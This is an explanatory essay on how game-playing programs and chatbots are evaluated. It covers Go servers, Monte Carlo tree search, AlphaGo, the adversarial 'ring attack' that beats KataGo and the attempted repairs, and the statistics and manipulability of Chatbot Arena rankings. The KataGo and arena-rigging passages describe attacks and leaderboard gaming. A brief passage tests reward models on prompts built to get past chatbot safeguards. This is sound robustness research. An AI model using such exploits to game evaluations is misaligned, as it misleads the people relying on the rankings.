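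The best-known annual event was the Ing Cup, which a Taiwanese foundation sponsored from 1987. The winning program then played young people of nearly professional strength. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, a program that beat them without a handicap would have earned over a million US dollars. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, report that a program first won with 17 handicap stones in 1991 and with 11 in 1997, and that none had won with nine by the last cup in 2000. A yearly match could show such large improvements, but programmers couldn't use it to test changes from week to week.

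### Three ways to play online

The No Name Go Server (NNGS) was an early internet server where people played Go. William Shubert worked on it but found that he couldn't add features without breaking the software players already used, according to KGS's *Server History*. In 2000 he opened his own server, soon called KGS, which kept a public archive of its games. KGS was mainly for people but let programs play too. A small team could find human opponents for its program at any hour, get it ranked on the same scale as they were, and study the games it lost. computer-go.info's *Go Servers that support Go-playing bots* also lists free publicity as a benefit and notes that running a bot takes little more than leaving a computer on overnight.

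Nick Wedd began running tournaments for programs on KGS early in 2005. His *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS* describes roughly monthly events on 9×9, 13×13 and 19×19 boards, using a Swiss system, in which programs play opponents with similar scores. Programmers could enter from home and play their rivals' latest versions on a known date. The *Ninth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, in December 2005, had two divisions. Programs in the Formal division could not share move-generating code, and the organisers had to know each author's real name. The Open division had looser conditions, so a modified copy of somebody else's program could presumably compete there. The world computer chess championship had no such division when the dispute over Rybka broke out.

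The Computer Go Server (CGOS), originally by Don Dailey, was open only to programs. It paired them, recorded the games and updated their Elo ratings around the clock. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) gives the time limits as 5 minutes on the 9×9 board and 20 minutes on the 19×19. The free program GNU Go had a fixed rating of 1800, which kept the scale from drifting as other programs joined and left.

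At that speed a program could play about a hundred 9×9 games in a day. Since Go has almost no draws, the standard error of a score over 100 games between equal players is 5 percentage points, or about 35 Elo points. Over the six rounds of a typical tournament, it is about 20 percentage points, or 140 Elo points. Programmers could therefore detect a moderate improvement within days on CGOS, but not from the monthly or annual events. However, each programmer supplied the computer, so CGOS ratings measured the program and its hardware together, unlike the chess rating lists.

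### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Go programmers had tried the methods that worked in chess, but these failed mainly because there was no quick way to judge who was ahead. Counting pieces works fairly well in chess, while in Go a few stones in the right place can outweigh a larger territory elsewhere. Size was a lesser obstacle. A position in Go offers around 200 moves, against fewer than 40 in chess, so looking at every move soon becomes impossible. But Coulom points out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that chess methods also failed in 9×9 Go, which has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn.

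In 1993 Bernd Brügmann tried an odd alternative. His program Gobble played many random games from the current position to the end, where scoring is easy, and preferred the moves that had led to the most wins. It played at about 25 kyu, close to a beginner, and few people followed it up. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone in 2006, adds a memory of which moves have done well so far. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

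1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves already in its tree, choosing at each position the one with the highest score.
2. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. From there it plays a quick, partly random game to the end, known as a simulation.
4. It records the result at every position in the tree that it passed through.

It then usually plays the move that it has simulated most often.

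The choice in the first step has to balance moves that look good against moves that the program has hardly tried. UCT, a version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, scores each move as

score = W/n + C × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that chose the move, W is how many of them the player won, N is the total number of simulations from that position, and C is a constant. The first part is the move's success rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries the move more often.

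Suppose C is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has won 48 out of 80, and move B has won 10 out of 20. A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84, and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next although A has a higher win rate. If B then loses five simulations in a row, its score falls to 0.83 and the program returns to A. Over time, most simulations go to the strongest moves for each side, so the average result at a position moves towards the value that a full minimax search would find. UCT provably finds the best move given unlimited time.

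### Crazy Stone, MoGo and Zen

Crazy Stone won the tenth KGS tournament, on a 9×9 board, ahead of eight other programs including GNU Go. Coulom called the result spectacular but thought luck was probably one of the main reasons for it, since the event had only six rounds. He then ran 100-game matches in private. With 16 minutes per game, Crazy Stone won 36 games against GNU Go, nearly three standard errors below an even score. So Crazy Stone was weaker than GNU Go, at least on the computer Coulom used for the matches. It became stronger when he gave it more time, which was a better sign for the method than the tournament result.

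MoGo, which Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang and others developed in France, was the first Go program to use UCT. The paper *MoGo* (Gelly, Wang and colleagues, 2006) lists the program's results by month, which makes its rise easy to follow. The British Go Association is the source for the later KGS ranks of Zen, a Japanese program.

| Date | Program and venue | Board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | MoGo on CGOS | 9×9 | rating 1650 |
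| Early August 2006 | MoGo on CGOS | 9×9 | rating 1920, first place |
| October 2006 | MoGo in KGS tournaments | 9×9 and 13×13 | won both |
| November 2006 | MoGo on CGOS | 9×9 | rating 2200 |
| December 2006 | MoGo in the KGS Formal division | 19×19 | second place |
| 2010 | Zen against people on KGS | 19×19 | 3 dan |
| 2012 | Zen against people on KGS | 19×19 | 6 dan |

MoGo gained 550 rating points on CGOS between July and November, enough that the November version would be expected to score 96% against the July version. Wang and Gelly report in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* that MoGo ranked first among 142 programs, so the result did not depend on a few lucky pairings.

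Progress on the full board took longer. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, put the strongest older programs at 6 kyu on KGS. When they wrote, Zen had reached 4 dan, in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked human players. Zen later reached 6 dan, eleven ranks above the older programs, but it did so in games with 15 seconds per move, a pace that hurts people more than computers. It also won Wedd's annual championship, which was decided by points from the monthly tournaments, every year from 2011 to 2017.

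### What the venues caused

The main ideas behind these gains came from research rather than from the servers. Coulom credited much of his inspiration to discussions with Bruno Bouzy and Guillaume Chaslot, who were already working on Monte Carlo methods for Go. UCT came from research on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must work out which of several slot machines pays best. MoGo combined UCT with the tree structure of Crazy Stone and with small patterns of stones inspired by Bouzy's program Indigo. MoGo's developers could have learned all of this from papers and conversations.

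The MoGo team also did most of its fine-tuning away from the servers. To make the simulated games look more sensible, it had the program answer the previous move locally when the stones around it matched one of the patterns. Nobody could tell in advance which changes would help. Using the same patterns all over the board made the simulations less accurate, and a simulated player that won more games on its own sometimes made the whole program worse. The team therefore had to test changes by playing games, which it did in private against GNU Go, a free program. MoGo's win rate rose from 47% with purely random simulations to 65% in August 2006 and 81% in November. A test of 800 games took 80 hours. GNU Go was probably more important to this work than either server, because the team could run as many games as it liked under fixed conditions.

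MoGo was tuned for months against one opponent, GNU Go, so the private tests could not show whether it had improved in general or only at beating that program. Games against other opponents on CGOS and KGS provided a check. MoGo rose on CGOS over the same period, against many different programs, which shows that most of the gain was general.

The public results probably also persuaded other programmers sooner. In *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*, Coulom notes that Brügmann's 1993 program was "not taken seriously". But within a few years of 2006, established programs such as Many Faces of Go and Aya were using tree search. A server would not have helped Brügmann, though, because his program really was weak. The method needed the tree, and probably also faster computers, before it could do well in any venue.

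CGOS was out of service from 2012 to 2015, according to *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020). The interruption was accidental, and Zen and Crazy Stone kept improving during it. In June 2013 Zen beat a leading professional with three handicap stones, one fewer than in its best result the year before. This suggests that established teams could manage without CGOS by then, though they still had the KGS tournaments. A single game at each handicap is also thin evidence.

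The criticism that tournaments narrowed chess research is hard to apply to Go, where competition helped a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, displace the old one. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues list uses of the method in scheduling, language processing and other fields. The servers helped it spread quickly, but its generality came from the people who designed it.

### AlphaGo and the servers

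AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. According to DeepMind's January 2016 paper in *Nature*, the first of these networks learned by predicting human moves in about 30 million positions from some 160,000 games between strong players on KGS. Shubert had set up the KGS archive so that people could review their games, and it became training data for AlphaGo. This is the clearest case of a Go server contributing to a program's strength, although KGS provided a collection of human games rather than an arena. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and became stronger than the original by playing against itself.

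AlphaGo did not appear in the public rankings, but DeepMind measured it against programs that had competed on KGS and CGOS, including Crazy Stone and Zen. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 1,100 Elo points. The opponents were too weak for a precise estimate, since one more defeat would have lowered it by about 120 points. When DeepMind gave these opponents four handicap stones, AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

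The public rankings were therefore badly out of date. In October 2015 Zen, that year's KGS champion, lost a match 3–1 to a German amateur. The same month, AlphaGo beat the European champion, the professional Fan Hui, 5–0, but outsiders learned of it only in January 2016. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for AlphaGo's match, whereas programs at a 2014 event ran on two-core laptops. An open arena can rank only the systems that enter, and a company with enough computing power, strong test opponents and money for a private match had little need to enter.

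DeepMind did use public servers for a later version of AlphaGo. Around the start of 2017, the program played top professionals on Asian servers under the name Master and won 60 games without a defeat. DeepMind revealed its identity afterwards. On the servers, AlphaGo could play a long series of games against many of the world's best players within days, which was not possible in a formal match. A program that lost one game in 20 would have had about a 5% chance of winning all 60. But the time limits were short, which favoured the computer, and opponents who didn't know what they were facing had little chance to look for its weaknesses.

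After DeepMind published AlphaGo's method, independent programmers adopted neural networks too. The spread was visible on CGOS, where Yamashita's graph of the highest ratings shows a big jump on the 19×19 board from 2016. The KGS tournaments were losing entrants by then. computer-go.info lists only two entrants for a slow-paced event in September 2017 and six for the 132nd tournament that November, both won by Zen.

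### The attack on KataGo

In 2019, David Wu released KataGo, a free Go engine that learns by playing against itself. It became the strongest engine anyone could download, and professionals used it to analyse their games. With moderate search, it is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat it without building a better Go player.

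The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but could not look inside it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, whereas a program in normal self-play learns from the moves of both sides. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it planned against KataGo rather than a perfect opponent. An untrained adversary would have lost nearly every game to the full engine, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo that did no search. As its win rate rose, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

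The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory that any human player would treat as lost. KataGo passed as if the game were over, and the adversary passed too. Under the strict computer rules, KataGo then got no points for the territory around those stones. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a further move could still change the result, and the trick failed in all 1,000 games.

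Training against the repaired version produced a more serious attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its evaluation often reflects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It also won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

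The adversary scores 97% against KataGo but loses to amateurs. When the researchers put it on KGS for a month for anyone to play, even novices beat it. A 97% score would normally mean a lead of more than 600 Elo points, but no single scale of strength can fit these results, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

Developing the attack took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, as well as unlimited access to a copy of its network. Keeping an engine private may not protect it, however, because a person can learn the attack and use it without that access. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing on KGS without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. He won even after giving it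 nine handicap stones, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anybody. He also beat Leela Zero, a different engine, and other people have used the attack against several more. The adversary itself won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, so a person who understood the idea could apply it more widely than the program that had discovered it.

The KataGo bot's rank on KGS was good evidence of how it would do against the people who normally played there. Those people were trying to play good Go, which rarely led to the positions in which the bot failed. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for three years without finding the weakness. A superhuman rating against ordinary opponents is therefore not evidence that an engine can withstand someone who sets out to break it. Testing for that requires opponents who look for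 failures, and a record of how much effort and access they needed.

One earlier warning came in 1998, when Martin Müller, a Go researcher, beat Many Faces of Go, then one of the best programs, after giving it 29 handicap stones. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010) describes that game and also a weakness of programs around 2010 in capturing races, where two groups of stones each survive only by capturing the other. The programs' simulations might give each side an even chance when one had clearly won. Programmers knew about that problem and had not solved it, whereas the ring attack took them by surprise.

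### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won again with a slightly different ring.

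In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks that had received more of this training, as well as two defences of their own. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table gives the results of newly trained adversaries in both studies. "Positions" is the number of positions KataGo examined per move.

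| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Positions | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring attack, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring attack, separately trained | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more. The KataGo that had been through nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier adversaries, yet the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% as much computing as the defence had. The defences did make attacks less reliable than against the original KataGo, and attackers needed much more computing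 to beat versions that searched deeply. But KataGo had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea, since to people the new rings looked hardly different from the old ones and were no harder to defend against.

For the other defence, the researchers changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and they suspected that this might make a large ring hard to recognise. They trained an engine of professional strength with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but the ring attack beat it too. Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is the likelier cause, because an engine that plays only opponents with its own strengths and blind spots is unlikely to learn that it misjudges these rings.

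## What a rating from pairwise contests can and cannot mean

The results of the attack on KataGo don't fit a single scale of strength, but Chatbot Arena places hundreds of models on one. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which produces scores even if its assumptions are false. Bradley-Terry assumes that strength is a single number, that opponents of equal strength are interchangeable, and that all the votes reflect the same taste.

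### How votes become scores

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B. If A's chance of winning each battle is p, the probability of that record is proportional to p^60 × (1 − p)^40, which is largest when p is 0.6. The Bradley-Terry gap in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which equals 70 Elo points. Statisticians call this method maximum likelihood estimation. With many models, the computer looks for the strengths that maximise

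log-likelihood = Σ w_ij × ln [ e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) ]

where s_i is the strength of model i, w_ij is the number of times i beat j, and the sum covers every i and j. At the maximum, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, long before Bradley and Terry, as Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, notes. Zermelo's method starts from any guess, multiplies each model's e^(s) by its actual wins divided by its predicted wins, and repeats this until the numbers settle.

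The method finds a single answer only if a chain of wins leads from every model to every other, according to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). An undefeated player breaks this condition. AlphaGo, which won 60 straight games under the name Master, would get an infinite rating against those opponents. Since only differences between strengths matter, someone also has to anchor the scale. Chatbot Arena did so by setting Mixtral 8x7B's score to 1114. It counts a tie as one win for each model, and a clear vote as two wins for the preferred model.

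The confidence intervals come from the shape of the log-likelihood near its maximum. If the peak is sharp, even a small change in the strengths makes the results much less probable, so the estimate is precise. For two models with n battles and a win probability of p,

standard error of the gap = 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

For the 60–40 result, the standard error is 0.20, or 35 Elo points. With 6,000 wins in 10,000 battles, it would be 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so after 100 battles A's lead could be anywhere between almost zero and about 140 points. Chatbot Arena used to estimate its intervals by drawing many random samples from its votes and recalculating the scores each time. *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code LMArena published in December 2025, uses a formula instead.

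Such intervals account for chance in which votes were cast, but they usually assume that the votes are independent and that the statistical model is correct. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that results between pairs of chatbots in a log of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes had about 1.7 times the variance expected under these assumptions. An interval that ignored the extra variance would need to be about 30% wider to account for it.

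### Why ranks change when scores are tied

Since November 2025, Arena has given every model its own rank and shown a "rank spread" beside it. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own, which was the site's old ranking rule. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. The scores below come from an example LMArena published with its ranking code. The spreads apply Arena's rule to only the ten models LMArena listed.

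| Rank | Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2–6 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 2–8 |
| 4 | o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 2–9 |
| 9 | Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1067 | 1059–1075 | 4–10 |

The fifth model, a version of ChatGPT-4o, was 1.25 points behind o3. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of that gap is about 4.8 points. Even if o3 really is 1.25 points stronger, a fresh set of votes of the same size would put ChatGPT-4o ahead about 40% of the time, with no change in either model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for their effect, changed which model ranked first.

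Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is too cautious. The March preview of Gemini ties with Llama 4 Maverick under that rule because both could be in fourth to sixth place, but their scores are 31 points apart, more than three standard errors. The spread depends on how many other models score in between, so it is a poor test of whether one particular model beats another.

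Another problem is that checking a ranking repeatedly raises the chance of a false result, which Fishtest's sequential test prevents for chess engines. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering the same test questions and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Rank intervals that should be wrong 5% of the time were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the runs. Chatbot rankings have the same problem because people look at them every day. Khosravi and Huo's method keeps its error rate however often anyone looks. It can report tiers, or which models are certainly in the top three, instead of exact ranks. It requires every model to answer the same questions, but they cite a related method for battles.

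### When strength is more than one number

In rock-paper-scissors, each option always beats one rival and always loses to the other. All three therefore get the same rating, and the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every pairing, even though the same side wins every time.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a cycle like this among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo used only the value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used only the policy network, which suggests moves. The value version usually beat the policy version, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen usually beat the value version. The researchers fitted ordinary Elo ratings to these three programs and five other versions of AlphaGo. They then tried an extended rating that gives each program two more numbers, x and y, and adds x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j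 to the log-odds that i beats j. This term can make A strong against B without making A strong against everyone.

| Pairing | Actual wins for the first program | Predicted by Elo | Predicted by the extended rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Some of the improvement comes from having three numbers per program, since extra numbers always fit the same results better. A fairer test is to predict results that were not used in the fitting. When Bakshi and colleagues did this with Chatbot Arena votes, allowing for cycles barely improved the predictions. Cycles among chatbots therefore seem to matter little on average, perhaps because thousands of different questions even out each chatbot's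 weaknesses.

The researchers did find that the gap in scores tends to understate the difference between versions of the same model. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas the two models' results against the same other opponents implied 60.3%. Between versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, relative to unrelated pairs, which turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. The researchers explain that near-copies give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more consistently. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the ranking, but a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should look at the battles between them.

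### When the choice of opponents decides the winner

A ranking can also go wrong without any cycle. Suppose three models play 100 games per pair, with these results:

- B beats A 55 to 45;
- A beats C 90 to 10;
- B beats C 60 to 40.

Suppose A, B and C play 100 games per pair. B beats A 55 to 45 and C 60 to 40, while A beats C 90 to 10. B has beaten both its rivals, but A has the most wins, with 135 to B's 115 and C's 50. The Bradley-Terry scores put A first, 51 Elo points ahead of B, and predict that A beats B 57 to 43. If C had never entered, B would be first by 35 points. With 10,000 games per pair and the same percentages, A's lead would still be 51 points, but its standard error would fall from about 30 points to 3, so the ranking would look certain.

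When every pair has played equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks players by total wins. This is because the fitted scores make each player's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If A has a higher score than B, the model predicts that A beats B more often than not and does better than B against everyone else. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total.

The Borda count gives the same order. Under this voting rule, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. A candidate's average points, as a share of the maximum, show how often voters prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. That share is 67.5% for A, 57.5% for B and 25% for C. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley-Terry scores rank candidates by Borda count even when voters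 have different preferences. The two rankings can differ when some pairs meet more often than others, as *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out. Chatbot Arena's pairings are uneven, but its weighting of the votes partly compensates.

In a Borda count, adding a candidate who can't win may change who does, which is a well-known weakness of the method. Each added copy of C gives A 90 more wins and B only 60, so A's lead over B grows by 30.

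| Number of Cs | A's wins | B's wins | Leader and lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 55 | B by 35 |
| 1 | 135 | 115 | A by 51 |
| 2 | 225 | 175 | A by 101 |
| 10 | 945 | 655 | A by 229 |

With enough copies, the games between A and B hardly count, and A's lead approaches 311 points, the gap that their results against C alone would give. This could happen in a real arena without anyone cheating, for example if several developers released similar small models. Someone could also do it deliberately. Fleisig and colleagues moved one model from 19th to 4th place in a set of Chatbot Arena votes by adding ten copies of a helpful opponent.

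Someone who wants the model that does best against a typical alternative could reasonably choose A, which ranks first, but what counts as typical depends on which models are in the arena. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, the mix of opponents would make no difference, because A's results against C would indicate the same strength as its results against B. In the example, however, A does far better against C than its result against B would suggest.

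### When voters disagree

Suppose an arena has two groups of visitors. The first group, 60% of visitors, prefers model A's answers to model B's 70% of the time, while the other 40% prefer A's only 20% of the time. Over all votes A wins 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, so the two models get equal scores. But A would lead by 147 points in a ranking based only on the first group's votes and trail by 241 in one based only on the second's. If the first group grows to 70% of visitors, A leads by 35 points overall, although neither model has changed.

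*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits Chatbot Arena votes by the language of the question and measures how often two languages, drawn in proportion to their votes, favour opposite models. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, this happened 42% to 47% of the time, usually because English differed from languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. Against Claude Opus 4, for instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better with non-English voters than it did overall. Other pairs of models showed less disagreement, and some reversals in languages with few votes may be chance. Language is also the only group label in the public data, so nobody can check for similar splits by age, profession or purpose.

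Votes also don't record how much an answer matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on university admission. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for university. If including the information makes an answer one unit less useful to 80% of users and 20 units more useful to the other 20%, the average user gains 3.2 units, but the answer loses 80% of the votes. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. They also warn that giving extra weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the result.

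They experimented with the scoring models that developers use to train chatbots, which normally rest on the same Bradley-Terry formula. They trained one on votes for the more helpful answer, one on votes for the less harmful answer, and one on both sets. They then tested each on prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the combined model 25%. The combined score hid the fact that an answer could be excellent by one standard and unacceptable by the other. Voting arenas have the same weakness when voters aren't asked which standard they are using.

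### What the alternatives cost

The simplest way to stop irrelevant models from changing the order is to rank each pair of models by which one won more of their head-to-head battles. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses this majority rule for benchmarks, where each task acts as a voter. In the three-model example, B comes first however many Cs there are. But the rule gives no winner when the results form a cycle, and it treats a 51–49 result the same as 90–10.

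Game theory offers a way to deal with cycles. Suppose two players each secretly choose a model and score points by how their models do against each other. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues' Nash averaging finds the best mix of models and rates every model by its results against that mix. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change the ratings, because the two copies share the original third. In the three-model example, B gets all the weight because it beats both the others.

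The weighting that keeps ratings stable when copies are added also makes them sensitive to small changes in other results. With all the weight on B, the ratings depend only on games against B, so C is 70 Elo points behind the leader and its 90–10 defeat by A has no effect. If A won six more of its games against B, it would lead that pairing 51–49 and take all the weight. C would then be 382 points behind, even though its own results were the same. Real arenas have many close pairings and little data on each. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* reports that Chatbot Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes per pair, and that its top model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. After 100 votes the standard error of a win rate is 5 percentage points, so chance would often decide which models get weight.

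Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the game to three players, one of whom chooses the questions. They used 500 questions and 17 models, then added up to 500 redundant questions on which the leading model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. It fell well down the Elo ranking after 250 of them, but stayed first in the three-player ranking. The method needs every pair of models compared on every question. This experiment repeated each comparison eight times, for a total of more than half a million judgements. Chatbot Arena has collected more votes than that, but its visitors ask their own questions and compare only two answers at a time, so the votes don't cover every pair on every question. The researchers instead used Gemini 1.5 Pro itself as the judge, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers.

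Whether a ranking should ignore repeated questions is also debatable. If many people ask for help with the same kind of spreadsheet because they need it, a good ranking should count it many times. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that methods of this kind leave no way to give important tasks more weight, and may judge systems on only a few tasks when plenty of data is available. But ordinary averages have a danger too. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, developers kept adding models that would top the Elo ranking, and the models improved mainly at the skill most common in the questions and little at the others.

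*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* proposes a method called You-Rank-We-Rank to deter developers from entering the same model several times in the hope that one copy scores high by chance. Each developer must rank its own models. If the scores from the votes put them in a different order, the models that are out of order all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two copies and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 990 and the second 1010, both get 990. If the first scores 1010 and the second 990, the scores stand. In both cases the developer's best score is that of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy brings almost no advantage. The method needs no extra votes, but developers must know the order of their own models and enter under one identity. It also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is right, and it would not fix the three-model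 example, because A's developer could enter ten copies of C, truthfully rank them all below A, and keep the lead.

When groups disagree, Khalaf and colleagues choose a mix of models that does as well as possible for the worst-served group. A game-theoretic mix computed from all the Chatbot Arena votes together put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version that protected each language group spread its weight over four models from four developers. In votes held back for testing, this version raised the win rate for the worst-served languages and modestly lowered it for the best-served. The result is an unranked set of good models, which suits a service that can send different questions to different models but gives a buyer no basis for choosing one of them.

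Separate scores for each task or language are easier to understand, and a buyer can look up the one that applies. But they need more votes, because splitting the same votes evenly among ten categories makes each interval about three times as wide. Many models that the overall ranking could separate would then be tied again. Having ten rankings also gives developers more chances to come first in one by luck.

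## What millions of votes on chatbots have measured

Chatbot Arena began in spring 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a collaboration between researchers at Berkeley and four other universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. By August 2024 the public log held 1.8 million battles. In 2026 the company Arena counted more than 82 million votes, presumably including those for its separate rankings of images, video and other tasks.

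### From a question to a score

When a visitor submits a request, the site picks two models to answer it. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours pairs whose results are still uncertain. In a simulation, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. For the overall scores, it needed only about 5% fewer votes than random pairing.

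The visitor reads the answers from the two unnamed models and votes, usually after a single exchange. Arena then decides whether the vote counts, using filters described in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One filter removes conversations in which the visitor tries to identify a model, for example by asking its name, and affects fewer than 4% of votes. Another limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10%.

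Since September 2025, a third filter has removed the votes of people who seem to vote arbitrarily, which is an easier problem than deliberate vote rigging. Chiang and colleagues tested an early method of this kind on 25 suspicious users and 25 ordinary ones. Its stricter setting caught 13 of the suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

If the Lisbon vote passes the filters, it is counted with all the others in the Bradley-Terry calculation. A model that its developer tested anonymously before release keeps a "preliminary" label until enough people have voted on the public version.

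The company can also change the mix of votes. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats, in which the visitor has chosen a model, into battles, and it has counted the votes from these battles since May. They involve longer and harder questions and more coding, so a model's score could change even if the model and the voters' taste stayed the same.

### Do visitors agree with experts?

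In their 2024 study, Chiang and colleagues used software to group visitors' questions by meaning and found 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. On samples of 30 questions, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 97% of the time in Python game programming but only 53% of the time in film recommendations, as judged by another version of GPT-4. The gap between two models in the overall ranking therefore depends on how many visitors ask about each topic.

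To check the votes, the researchers took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and looked up facts online.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Visitors' votes for GPT-4 Turbo | Two experts' votes for it | Visitors' agreement with each expert | Agreement between experts |
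|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% |
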